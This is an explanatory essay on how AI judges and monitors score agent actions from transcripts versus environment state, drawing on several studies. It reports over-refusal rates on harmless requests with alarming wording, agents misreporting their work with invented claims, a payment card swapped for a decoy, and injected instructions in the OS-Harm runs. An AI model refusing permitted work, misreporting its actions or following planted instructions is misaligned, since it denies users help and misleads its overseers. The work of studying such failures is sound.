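# Judging an AI's described actions versus their actual consequences

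## What does a judge score when it scores an AI's action?

Developers rely largely on scores from a person or another model when they train AI systems and decide whether to release or block them. The grader can read the whole output of a system that only writes text. But when a system sends a file, edits a database or books a flight, the grader usually reads an account of the action, while the consequences people care about occur in an inbox, on a disk or in a bank account. The account can look harmless even when the action is harmful.

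*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) gives an example, not taken from its test data, in which a user asks an AI system to send a slide deck to a mailing group. The system sends the right deck to the right group, and the record of its steps looks like a routine internal email. But one member of the group has an outside address, which appears in the group's membership list and not in the record. A language model that reads only the record judges the action harmless, while a second model that can look up other information checks the membership list and finds the outside address.

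An *agent* is an AI system, now usually a language model, that works through tools. It issues a command or a click, reads the result and continues. The *transcript*, which many papers call a trajectory, is the record of those steps, including the tool calls, the tool results and the agent's messages. The *environment state* is the actual condition of the files, accounts, machines or people that the action affects, including the membership list. A *judge* is the person or system that gives the score, such as a human rater, a language model with a rubric, or a *reward model*, which developers train on people's ratings so that they can use its scores to train another model. A *value model* is a judge that has learned to score actions or outcomes as people would based on their own values.

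The *description* is what the judge receives about the action. An *observation* is the part of the environment state that reaches the judge through a log, a screen or a sensor. A *latent variable* is a fact that the judge does not observe directly, such as the outsider's address. Even a judge that can freely inspect the machine works from observations. Setia and colleagues gave a judge read-only tools, and in one case it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed, because it had no copy of the earlier state. In another case, it checked before the harmful effect had occurred.

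A judge can score an action before or after it happens. Beforehand, it reads a plan or a request and has to predict the consequences. Approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate highest, depend on this kind of judgement. Afterwards, it reads a transcript. Some of the consequences have occurred by then, but the judge sees only those that the tools returned. In the mailing-group case, waiting helps the judge very little, because neither the request nor the transcript lists the group's members. The request names a deck and a group, and the transcript adds a command and perhaps a confirmation that the message went out.

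### The gap in three parts

Let s be the environment state when the agent acts, a the action, and d the description that the judge receives. U is the true value of the consequences by the standards of the people concerned, and V(d) is the judge's score. The same action in the same state can have different consequences. For example, the outsider may never open the file. A fair score would therefore equal E[U|s,a], the expected value of U given the state and the action. The judge's error on this action is E[U|s,a] − V(d), which is negative when the judge scores the action too high.

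Two quantities in between help to locate the error. E[U|d] is the expected value given only the description: take every situation in which the same description could have arisen, weight each by its true frequency, and average. E_J[U|d] is the same average with the judge's own beliefs in place of the true frequencies. Both still price the outcomes as people would. Subtract and add each of them once, and the error becomes a sum:

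- missing information: E[U|s,a] − E[U|d]
- wrong prediction: E[U|d] − E_J[U|d]
- wrong valuation: E_J[U|d] − V(d)

Missing information causes the part of the judge's error that no reader of the description d, however wise, could have avoided. Wrong prediction causes the part that a reader with better knowledge of the world would have avoided given the same text. The rest is wrong valuation, where the judge values the outcomes it predicts differently from the people it stands in for.

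Setia and colleagues give no numbers for the mailing group, so these are invented. A safe send is worth +1 and a leak −100. This group does contain an outsider, which for simplicity makes a leak certain. Of all groups that look like this one in a transcript, 5% contain an outsider. The judge assumes that only 0.1% do, and it values a leak at −50 instead of −100.

| Quantity | Working | Value |
|---|---|---|
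| Expected value given the real state | the outsider is there | −100 |
| Expected value given the description | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−100) | −4.05 |
| The same, with the judge's beliefs | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−100) | 0.899 |
| The judge's score | 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−50) | 0.949 |

The total error is −100.949. Missing information accounts for −95.95 of it (about 95%), wrong prediction for −4.949 (about 5%) and wrong valuation for −0.05 (about 0.05%). Wrong valuation contributes this little even though the judge's values are badly off on the one outcome that matters.

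That last figure understates the judge's valuation error because, without the membership list, the judge multiplies that error by a probability of one in a thousand. If the judge sees the list, its score drops to −50 against a true value of −100, and all of the remaining error comes from wrong valuation.

Still, if not sending is worth 0, the judge refuses when it has the list, even with the wrong value for a leak. With that same wrong value and no list, but a correct belief about outsiders, it scores the send at −1.55 and also refuses. With perfect values and its original beliefs, it scores the send at 0.899 and approves it. In this example, better facts would have prevented the leak, while better values alone would not have changed the decision.

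The example also shows how such a judge could seem reliable. In the 95 groups out of 100 that have no outsider, the true value is +1, the score is 0.949 and the total error is about 0.05. Somebody who audits ten sends at random has a 60% chance of finding no leak. The missing-information term averages out to zero across all the groups, so retraining the judge on the same descriptions cannot reduce it in individual cases, which requires a fuller description.

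### The value misspecification dispute

Much early writing on AI alignment concerned valuation, the problem of stating what people want in a form that a machine can use. In an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a building, and the wish comes true in ways that ignore everything else the wisher cares about, such as her health. Language models were later able to handle such cases with ordinary common sense, which in 2023 set off a long argument over how much of the problem remained.

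Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) distinguishes an AI that understands human values from a function that people can query and that tells them openly how good an outcome is. An AI with that understanding may still be of no use as a judge, because it might lie or stay silent. Barnett read MIRI's researchers as having expected the function to be hard to build, and he thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, came close to it. In his view, GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad about as well as an average person, "albeit in a text format". He expected that people would soon be able to ask a successor whether an outcome was good and use the reply as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that alignment as a whole was easy.

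The MIRI researchers replied in the thread under Barnett's post. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what a human will approve of, and that the difficulty was getting the right thing into its preferences. Barnett replied that he had never said otherwise. After Barnett restated the claim, Rob Bensinger said he did not think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem. Nate Soares denied that ordinary people can directly pick out concepts that are safe to give a superintelligent optimiser, so a model that matches ordinary people would not pick them out either.

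Much of this dispute is about who had believed what, which matters less here than a passage Barnett quoted to support his reading. The passage, from the online reference site Arbital, describes the ideal solution as a function that takes a "complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns its true value. According to the passage, a superintelligence would be good at working out the state of the universe for itself, so this function would probably solve "the whole problem". This supports Barnett's claim that such a function was once thought to be very valuable, though "the whole problem" may mean only the problem of identifying values.

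But GPT-4 received a paragraph of text, whereas the function in the passage receives a complete description of the universe. In the passage, the superintelligence collects the facts and does the guesswork, so the function only has to assign a value.

The questions that people put to language models in this debate contain everything that bears on the answer, and all of it is true by stipulation. In Soares's example, Alice is in labour and has to reach a hospital, but the car has a flat tyre. Nobody has to wonder whether she is really in labour. A good answer is therefore evidence that the model values described outcomes roughly as people do, and so that wrong valuation is a small source of error on familiar cases. Anyone who expected that error to stay large until very late should take this seriously, and Bensinger did grant that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such command of language so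 early. But the answer doesn't test whether a model would have thought to check the mailing group. Even a model with flawless moral judgement would approve the leak if it had the same transcript and the same beliefs about outsiders.

Barnett's proposal runs into this problem once it is made concrete. In the thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, spelled out the proposal as asking the model whether an outcome is good or bad, using its replies as a reward model, and training an agent on all sorts of tasks while the reward model grades the immediate results. Barnett accepted this with caveats and thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction. He also listed what it would still need, including a way to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. In Kokotajlo's sketch, the outcome is a placeholder in a prompt, and if the log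 of the send fills it, the reward model grades the log. Kokotajlo raised a different worry, about what the agent would end up aiming at if it could tamper with the reward model.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, came closer to the point when he asked how much a system's good record in text would tell anyone about a system that acts in a richer world. He suggested that the same AI might be safe as a chatbot and unsafe as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to exploit any difference between its values and people's. He also wondered whether everything could be translated into text. A commenter called Linch expected little difference between text and everything else, at least for human values, and doubted that words are mere shadows of thought. Linch may well be right about values, but the trouble with the mailing group was that nobody had written down that one member was external, a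 fact that is easy to put into words.

One critic in the thread compared asking GPT-4 what is good with dialling a random phone number and asking whoever picks up. Someone objected that the stranger fails because she lacks context. She does not know the decision and could not take in all of its background, whereas a language model built into the deciding system would share what that system knows. The objection seems fair for a model in that position, but a judge that reads a transcript afterwards is much closer to the stranger.

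Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, finds a more general argument for optimism persuasive. It starts from the premise that evaluating something is usually easier than producing it. That is plausible when the evaluator can see the whole product, as with a proof or a poem. But to evaluate the agent's email, someone has to open the membership list, which is no easier for the judge than it would have been for the agent. It is harder, if anything, since the agent already had access to the mail system.

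Wrong valuation may also become a larger problem in unfamiliar cases. Conitzer argues that a superintelligent AI would probably have options that humans could not have imagined, and that human concepts would fit them awkwardly at best. He admits that he cannot give a direct example, because any example he thought of would be one that a human had imagined. That makes the claim hard to test, but not unreasonable. If he is right, sensible replies about Alice and her flat tyre are weak evidence of how a model would value such options, and it would be hard even to write the description d for the model to value.

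## How well can a judge foresee results from a written description?

People can test a judge's predictions on ordinary plans, but not yet on options that no human has imagined. Someone writes down a plan, the judge predicts how it will turn out, and then someone carries it out. Most of the evidence comes from research plans, because an experiment usually produces a number that people can compare with the prediction. A judge can also fail in a more basic way, by basing its verdict on the wording of the description without considering the results at all.

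### Alarming words and harmful results

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, call this failure *consequence-blindness*. They label each request sent to a language model by its *semantic risk* and its *outcome risk*. Semantic risk is high when the wording around the request sounds dangerous, and outcome risk is high when a full answer would cause real-world harm. The requests below are invented, though the one about Python adapts an example from the paper.

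| Semantic risk | Outcome risk | Request | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | I collect old padlocks. How do I stop them rusting? | answer |
| high | low | A Python process is murdering my laptop. How do I kill it? | answer |
| low | high | I'm planning a surprise for my neighbour. How do I open her front door without a key? | refuse |
| high | high | I want to burgle my neighbour. How do I open her front door without a key? | refuse |

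A model that judges requests by their wording handles the padlocks and the burglary correctly without considering consequences. But it also refuses to help with the Python process and explains how to get through the neighbour's door. In these cases, the model is deciding whether to answer rather than scoring another system's action, but it still has to predict from text what would happen next.

The benchmark, CB-Bench, has 600 requests in 150 groups of four, on 15 topics that include gene editing, credit cards and lockpicking. Each request has a background sentence that sets the semantic risk and a question that sets the outcome risk. GPT-4o wrote the requests and people filtered them. GPT-4o also graded the responses, after a trial on 100 answers in which it agreed with human annotators more often than two other models did.

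None of the 12 models did well on both kinds of mismatch. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an error rate of 18% on harmful requests in mild wording and 65% on harmless requests in alarming wording. A Llama model trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs got 84% of the harmful requests wrong and 9% of the harmless ones. The best-balanced model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, had error rates of 20% on harmful requests and 38% on harmless ones, and its reasoning version refused more of the harmless requests (57%). All 12 are fairly small models with public weights, so these results are weak evidence about the largest systems of 2026.

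As a remedy, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 4,000 example answers that reason about consequences before deciding. Qwen2.5-7B's error rate on mild-sounding harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.7%, but its error rate on alarming-sounding harmless ones rose from 26.0% to 53.2%. Mistral-7B changed similarly. Most of this looks like extra caution, because training Qwen with ordinary safety reasoning produced nearly the same shift, with error rates of 19.5% and 55.0%. Training with reasoning about consequences gave slightly lower rates of both errors. The extra caution didn't show up on XSTest, a separate set of harmless requests with alarming words, where the retrained Qwen model answered about 71%, up from 66%.

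The models' internal activations may contain more information about outcomes than their answers show. Wu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Qwen's activations, using only requests where the two labels agreed, then tested it on requests where they differed. The classifier distinguished harmful from harmless outcomes almost perfectly in the middle layers, but its accuracy dropped again in the later layers.

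However, nobody carried out these requests. The outcome label records what the benchmark's builders expected to happen, so a model scores well when its predictions match theirs.

### Giving the judge more facts

In the mailing-group case, the judge lacked one fact. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing whether a judge would use such a fact if it had it. The study used 13 language-model judges, three of them built for safety work. Each judge read a user's request and a written policy, then classified the request as safe or unsafe. In some runs, it also received a short note explaining a slang term or event it might not know.

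The notes helped when the material was new. They raised the judges' average F1 by 0.06 on 194 English requests built around words and events from after July 2024. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed unsafe requests and false alarms. On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the notes did not consistently help, and the judges kept their verdicts on more than 70% of the samples. The notes never changed the right answer, so a judge that was already right should have kept its verdict. But verdicts changed about twice as often on the new material, and more often when a request contained rare words. The judges seem to have used new information mainly where their initial verdicts weren't firm.

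Changing the policy gave a cleaner test because it changed the right answer for some requests. One altered policy declared any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made even neutral information on a sensitive subject unsafe. On the multilingual requests, the judges should have changed over 15% of their verdicts but changed only about 5%. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", the judges followed the altered policies more than twice as well. So the judges could apply the definitions, but what they had already learned to call safe got in the way.

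This second result is about what counts as bad, which is more a question of values than of foresight. The notes explained what words meant, so neither experiment shows what a judge does with a plain fact about the world, such as an outside address on a mailing list. Together, though, they make it risky to assume that a fuller description will change the verdict of a judge that has already decided.

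### Research ideas before and after the experiment

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), researchers carried out plans that expert reviewers had scored in an earlier study. The plans were ideas for natural language processing research, all proposing new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details such as datasets but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, some of whom had also reviewed for the earlier study, scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas had come from.

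| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before the experiments and trailed on all four afterwards. Their scores fell further, by a statistically significant margin on every measure. The evidence that they ended up behind is weaker. None of the final differences is significant if each idea counts once. Some are significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but several reviews of the same project are hardly independent evidence.

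The early reviewers often scored an idea on the assumption that it would work. One called the result "pretty hard to predict" and then described how good the paper would be if the experiments succeeded. They also rarely noticed missing comparisons or heavy computing requirements, which were easier to see in the finished projects. They gave some credit for plans that were later changed. One AI proposal won praise for its plan to have native speakers rate the outputs, but the researcher who carried it out used a language model instead, and a later reviewer marked the project down for that. Researchers dropped human evaluations from six AI ideas in this way, but the gap remains when Si and colleagues leave all six out.

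The AI ideas lost a full point on novelty, while the human ideas lost almost nothing. This is a little odd, because whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. The AI proposals may have seemed newer than they were, so that the first reviewers misjudged the ideas themselves as well as their prospects. The study can't settle this, because the second-round reviewers read a different kind of document and only some of them had taken part in the first round.

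The correlations give more reason than the averages to doubt that such scores can help people choose between plans. An idea's score before the experiment was mostly only weakly related to its score afterwards. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so proposals rated more exciting tended to be rated less exciting once carried out. The final scores are still opinions, though better-informed ones. The AI ideas came from a model that is now several generations old, and a current model might well propose better ones.

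### Forecasts that beat the experts

Language models have done much better at a narrower task. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, showed a model two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would do better on more benchmarks. They took the pairs from conference papers and left the results out of the descriptions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a search tool limited to papers from before June 2024. On 1,585 pairs, each with an idea from after that date, this system was right 77% of the time.

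Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, and other leading models did about as well. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which slightly understates the models' performance. Each model saw every pair twice, once in each order, and a change of answer counted as an error, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

The comparison with people is much smaller. It covers 45 pairs, each judged by a majority vote of five NLP researchers. The researchers were right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. Even a panel of the best expert on each topic, chosen with the answers known, got only 27. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 pairs of ideas that were unpublished at the time, taken from the ideation project that Si and colleagues had used. The system got 21 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. So the skill quite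 likely carries over to unpublished ideas, but this is not certain.

Later models seem to predict results with less help. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and a DeepSeek model compared 18,438 pairs of machine-learning solutions and predicted which would perform better without running them. They beat both chance and a rule that always favours the more complex solution by more than ten percentage points.

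Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether language models could predict the size of a change's effect as well as its direction. Language models proposed changes to working programs on eight machine-learning tasks, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it, then implemented them and ran the training. Five models saw the task, the code, its current score and the proposed change, and predicted the new score for 269 of these changes. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, getting the direction right for 82% of them. Its predictions shared about half their variance with the actual changes in score (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra got the direction right for 76%, with an R² of 0.38. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues estimate that picking the change Opus 5.5 ranks highest would bring, on average, about 70% of the gain from picking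 the best one.

When a change was large, all five models predicted a smaller one. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2. Bansal and colleagues call this underestimation, but a forecaster with incomplete information should predict less extreme values. Somebody who relies on a forecast needs to know how large the actual change will be, on average, for a given prediction. To estimate this, we can divide R² by the slope of the fitted line, which for Opus 5.5 is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. A predicted gain of one standard deviation therefore corresponds to an actual gain of about 0.8 on average, or about 0.7 for GPT-6 Astra. A judge that approves whatever has the highest forecast will usually get somewhat less than it expected, even though its forecasts look cautious.

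Models have also done well at predicting the results of experiments with people. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, GPT-4 simulated how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments with 469 measured effects. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies that appeared after its training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* by Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found correlations of 0.89 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for 119 experts, though on a single large experiment.

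The widely known result in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) is weaker evidence of foresight than it may appear. As Wen and colleagues point out, the task was to tell a real abstract from a copy with altered results. A judge doing this task can see the true result and only has to recognise it.

### Where foresight works

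Familiarity with the kind of result being predicted explains part of the difference. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), records of past experiments in the same research environment improved a model's ranking of new ones in all five environments, raising the rank correlation by 0.27 on average. Wen and colleagues also got their large improvement from past outcomes. The early reviewers in Si's study were experienced in their field, but probably few had seen a large batch of proposals together with the results.

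Scores drop sharply on unfamiliar problems. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Models answered 14% to 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. Unlike the models, the experts could tell when they were guessing. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without running the experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable. The models' accuracy stayed around 20% regardless of the confidence they reported. This difference may matter more for a judge than average accuracy, because a judge that can tell when it is guessing can ask for a test run or withhold approval.

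Even within machine learning, the averages conceal large differences between tasks. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. Someone who had checked it only on the first task would have trusted it far too much on the second.

Short causal chains also help, although the evidence is indirect. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 psychology experiments with language models in place of human participants. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects, where one factor changes the outcome, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Interactions are often harder to detect in people too, so complexity may not explain the whole gap. *MLE-World* (2026) found a similar weakness in a model trained to predict what happens when a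 program runs. This predictor did worst on timeouts, because it had to estimate the running time from the model's size, the amount of data and the number of passes through the data. How often an outcome had appeared in training mattered less than whether the input showed what would cause it.

No judge can avoid all forecasting error, because some of it comes from chance. *TasteVal* (2026) ran 24 machine-learning experiments nine times each, changing only the random seed, and used the spread in results to estimate how much error a perfect forecaster would still make. Most actions outside a computer can't be repeated like this, so nobody knows how much of the error in forecasting their results is unavoidable.

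The purpose of the description probably matters too. Wen and colleagues had all their ideas summarised in one standard format. For older methods they went back to the original papers, because researchers proposing a new method tend to describe its rivals briefly and sometimes unfairly. But Si's reviewers read proposals, which are usually written to make an idea look worth doing. None of these studies varied how persuasively the same idea was described, so the comparison is only suggestive. In pairs where the more mathematical idea was the worse one, Wen and colleagues found that the mathematics often misled the experts but not the system. Appearances did affect the system, though. Across 289 features that might have swayed it, it was right 81% of the time when the winning idea had the feature and 69% when it didn't.

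Wen and colleagues suggest using such a predictor as a reward model for systems that generate ideas, and so does *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026). The generator would then be rewarded for writing whatever the predictor scores highly. None of the accuracy figures above come from descriptions written under that incentive.

The forecasting tests also gave the judge a lot of help by specifying the outcome to predict, such as which method would score higher or how a survey answer would shift. A judge of an agent's action has to identify the outcomes that matter before it can estimate any of them. In the example, a model might have given a sensible figure if asked for the chance that the slide deck would reach somebody outside the company, but nothing in the transcript suggested that question.

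## How often does a transcript mislead a judge about what an agent did?

A judge that scores an action afterwards can check its results instead of predicting them, using both the transcript and the environment state the agent left behind. In the mailing-group case, only the environment state would have revealed the outsider.

A *fixed check* or a language model can examine either source. A fixed check is a program written in advance to test for a particular fact. It is cheap to run and gives the same answer every time, but it finds only what its author anticipated. A language model can work from a general definition of harm, so it may recognise a case that nobody listed, but it costs more to run and may give a different answer when run again.

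| Source | Fixed check | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | search the steps for a forbidden command | read the steps and grade them against a rubric |
| Environment state | test whether a particular file exists | inspect files and accounts with read-only tools |

According to Setia and colleagues, safety tests already used three of these combinations. Developers had language models inspect the state to check whether agents had finished their tasks, but not to look for harm.

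### One judge, three sets of evidence

Setia and colleagues gave all three judges the same model, definition of harm and reasoning setting, and varied only the evidence. The *transcript judge* read the request, the agent's steps and its final message. The *state judge* inspected the environment with read-only tools and never saw the transcript. The *combined judge* had both the transcript and the tools.

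They used three test environments. In the first, an agent with command-line access carried out harmful tasks on a file system, such as copying private data. In the second, an agent worked in a web browser, where the harms included stealing payment details and tampering with saved settings. The third, OS-Harm, is an existing set of 150 recorded desktop runs. In some, the user asks for something harmful. In others, the agent encounters instructions planted in a document or web page. In the rest, the agent may cause harm through its own mistake.

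| Test environment | Harms | Both judges caught | State judge only | Transcript judge only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 28 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Browser | 22 | 5 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| OS-Harm | 61 | 33 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Total | 127 | 66 | 33 | 10 | 18 |

The transcript judge missed 51 of the 127 harms (40%), and the state judge caught 33 of those. The state judge missed 28 (22%).

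The state judge caught 89% of the file-system harms against the transcript judge's 68%, and 95% of the browser harms against 23%, but it did slightly worse on OS-Harm, with 64% against 67%. The gap is largest for browser harms, probably because readers can usually tell what a typed command does from its text, but can't tell what a click does from a record of it. In one browser run, the agent replaced the user's saved payment card with a decoy, but the transcript showed only that it had written a card.

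The way the runs were labelled probably explains part of the reversal. In the file system and the browser, a separate program checked the environment for harm. People labelled the OS-Harm runs from the transcripts, so they could easily miss harm that was visible only in the environment state. Each labelling method favours the judge that reads the same source as the labeller. The 40% therefore depends on the mix of environments and is not a general rate at which transcripts mislead judges.

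On the 86 harmless OS-Harm runs, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge 14. Some of the 14 may be real harms that the human labellers couldn't see. Setia and colleagues suspect instead that their state judge reacts to environments that merely look disturbed, and they suggest making it cite specific evidence for each harm it reports. On the 53 harmless browser runs, the state judge raised no false alarms but gave no verdict on 26.

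### Two judges or one?

Flagging a run whenever either judge reports harm catches 109 of the 127 harms (86%). The combined judge had the same evidence but caught fewer. On OS-Harm it caught 69%, while the two separate judges together caught 77%. In the other two environments the difference was only one or two runs.

The combined judge also checked less. On the same 150 OS-Harm runs, it averaged 12.6 tool calls per run, against 24.1 for the state judge. It seems to have relied on the transcript and stopped investigating. In one browser run, the state judge found the harm, but the combined judge reported none.

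It is less clear whether inspecting less made the combined judge miss more harms. According to the paper's abstract, it missed more than the state judge, but the detailed results show this only in the browser. The combined judge missed fewer harms in the file system and on OS-Harm, where it missed 19 and the state judge missed 22. When GPT-4.1 judged about half of the OS-Harm runs, it too caught more harms with both sources than with the state alone. So adding the transcript probably helped overall, even though the judge then inspected less. Using two separate judges caught more harms than the combined judge, but cost about 1.7 times as much. On OS-Harm, the two judges raised 15 false alarms, compared with the combined judge's 14.

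Setia and colleagues recommend keeping the two verdicts separate and looking more closely when they disagree. On OS-Harm, the judges disagreed on 24 of 147 runs, and the transcript judge matched the human labels on 17 of these. The judges agreed on the other 123 runs but were both wrong on 19 of them, mostly because both missed a harm.

These results come from small samples. Each environment had one agent, the file system and browser agents attempted each task variant only once, and nobody reran the judges to check whether their verdicts were stable. Task framing may also sway the transcript judge, but a small test found no statistically significant differences.

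### Why recall can mislead

The percentages of harms caught measure *recall*, the share of bad runs that a judge flags. A judge that flags everything has 100% recall, so people usually report false alarms as well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows that recall can also mislead in a less obvious way.

He built a simulated customer-support desk where a script looks up orders, checks whether customers qualify for refunds and pays them. The script always follows the rules, which gave him 100 clean runs. A program then altered one step at a time to create 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of fault. Four of the six leave the final reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer qualifies.

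A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters then read only the customer's request and the final reply, and judged whether the agent had handled the case well. For those four kinds of fault, its input was identical to that of the clean run, so it had no way to detect them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the kind.

The judge was suspicious of certain cases even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly passed on a request from the wrong customer, for a non-refundable item or after the deadline. Some faults can occur only where a refund is due, so they fell in cases the judge already distrusted. Someone who saw only the recall for each kind of fault would think the judge was good at spotting some kinds and poor at others.

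Mohammadi addresses this by comparing each faulty run with the clean run it came from. A pair scores 1 if the judge flags only the faulty run, −1 if it flags only the clean one, and 0 if it flags both or neither. *Paired discrimination* is the average score over all pairs, so it is 0 for a judge that flags both versions equally often, including one that flags everything or nothing. On the four kinds of fault that leave the reply unchanged, the Qwen judge's paired discrimination was exactly 0. Across all six kinds, its recall was 61% but its paired discrimination was only 0.16, and it flagged 33 of the 100 clean runs.

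A smaller Llama model, which saw every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, with a recall of 99% but a paired discrimination of about −0.01. Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi repeated the Qwen test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, recall on the four undetectable kinds of fault fell to 20–26%, while paired discrimination stayed at 0.

The same Qwen model did much better when it could read every step and was told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that had left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. Mohammadi also tested these two changes separately. The judge still had no ability to detect these faults when it was told to check each step but could read only the reply. It reached 0.69 when it could read every step but was asked only about the reply.

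Even then, it often failed to compare the agent's claims with the record. In one kind of fault, the program added an invented promise or claim to the reply. One reply included a claim that the agent had cancelled a subscription, though no step in the transcript mentioned a cancellation. The judge went through all the steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and approved the run with 92% confidence. It missed 41 of the 50 faults of this kind, and eight of the nine it caught used the same sentence.

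Planted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Mohammadi had the Qwen model act as the agent for 60 runs, and a rule-based check found 13 failures, all cases where the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops. It also flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. The judge that read only the reply flagged 11 of the 13 failures, but also 18 of the other 47 runs. These numbers are small, and some of those 47 runs may also have been faulty, because the rules could not detect every kind of fault.

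### What the extra flags cost

The harmful and harmless runs in OS-Harm involve different tasks, so a paired comparison isn't possible. A rougher test is to subtract the false-alarm rate from recall. This gives 60 percentage points for the transcript judge, 48 for the state judge and 60 for flagging a run when either judge does. By this measure, adding the state judge to the transcript judge brings no improvement. It catches six more harms but also raises nine more false alarms.

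Catching six more harms may be worth nine more false alarms if each harm is serious and somebody can review the flags. But 61 of the 147 runs in this comparison were harmful, and in ordinary use the share would probably be much lower. If 1% of runs were harmful and the judges' error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 runs the transcript judge would catch about 67 of the 100 harms and raise about 690 false alarms. Using both judges would catch about 77 and raise about 1,730. A reviewer would read about 23 flagged runs for each real harm, instead of about 11 with the transcript judge alone.

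In the file-system and browser tests, the state judge caught many more harms without raising any false alarms. But only one file-system run was free of harm, so false alarms could hardly have shown up in that test.

### Checking whether the agent finished the job

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 ordinary tasks in 33 desktop applications, along with programs that check the result in each application's files or internal data. Human annotators judged whether the agent had completed its task in 120 finished runs. The programmed checks agreed with them on 113 runs (94%), while a language-model judge, which read the agent's steps and could call up screenshots, agreed on 95 (79%).

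Many of the judge's mistakes involved details that are hard to see on a screen. An agent might type two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, or format the wrong selection. The result can look right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the spreadsheet file can detect the error.

The programmed checks needed repairs before they did this well. Wei and colleagues ran 450 simple tasks and compared the checks with a language model's evaluation. They found 76 runs where the check was at fault, and an automated process repaired 68 of them. On the set of 120 runs, the checks' agreement with people rose from about 85% to about 94% after the repairs, so the first version was only modestly better than the language-model judge. The benchmark also favours programmed checks, because Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that code could not fully check. For instance, a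 program may find an arrow and two boxes in a diagram but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them.

A language model can also inspect the results itself. In *AJ-Bench*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 516 transcripts from 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, or office software. For the file, database and office tasks, they replayed the agent's actions to restore the environment to its final state, then let a judge explore it and read the transcript. For web research, the judge could search the web. With these tools, GPT-5-mini's average F1 rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77.

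A judge without tools that gets an F1 of around 0.6 on the file and database tasks may be little better than guessing. Shi and colleagues tried to balance successes and failures in these tasks, and when half the runs are successes, a judge that calls every run a success gets an F1 of 0.67.

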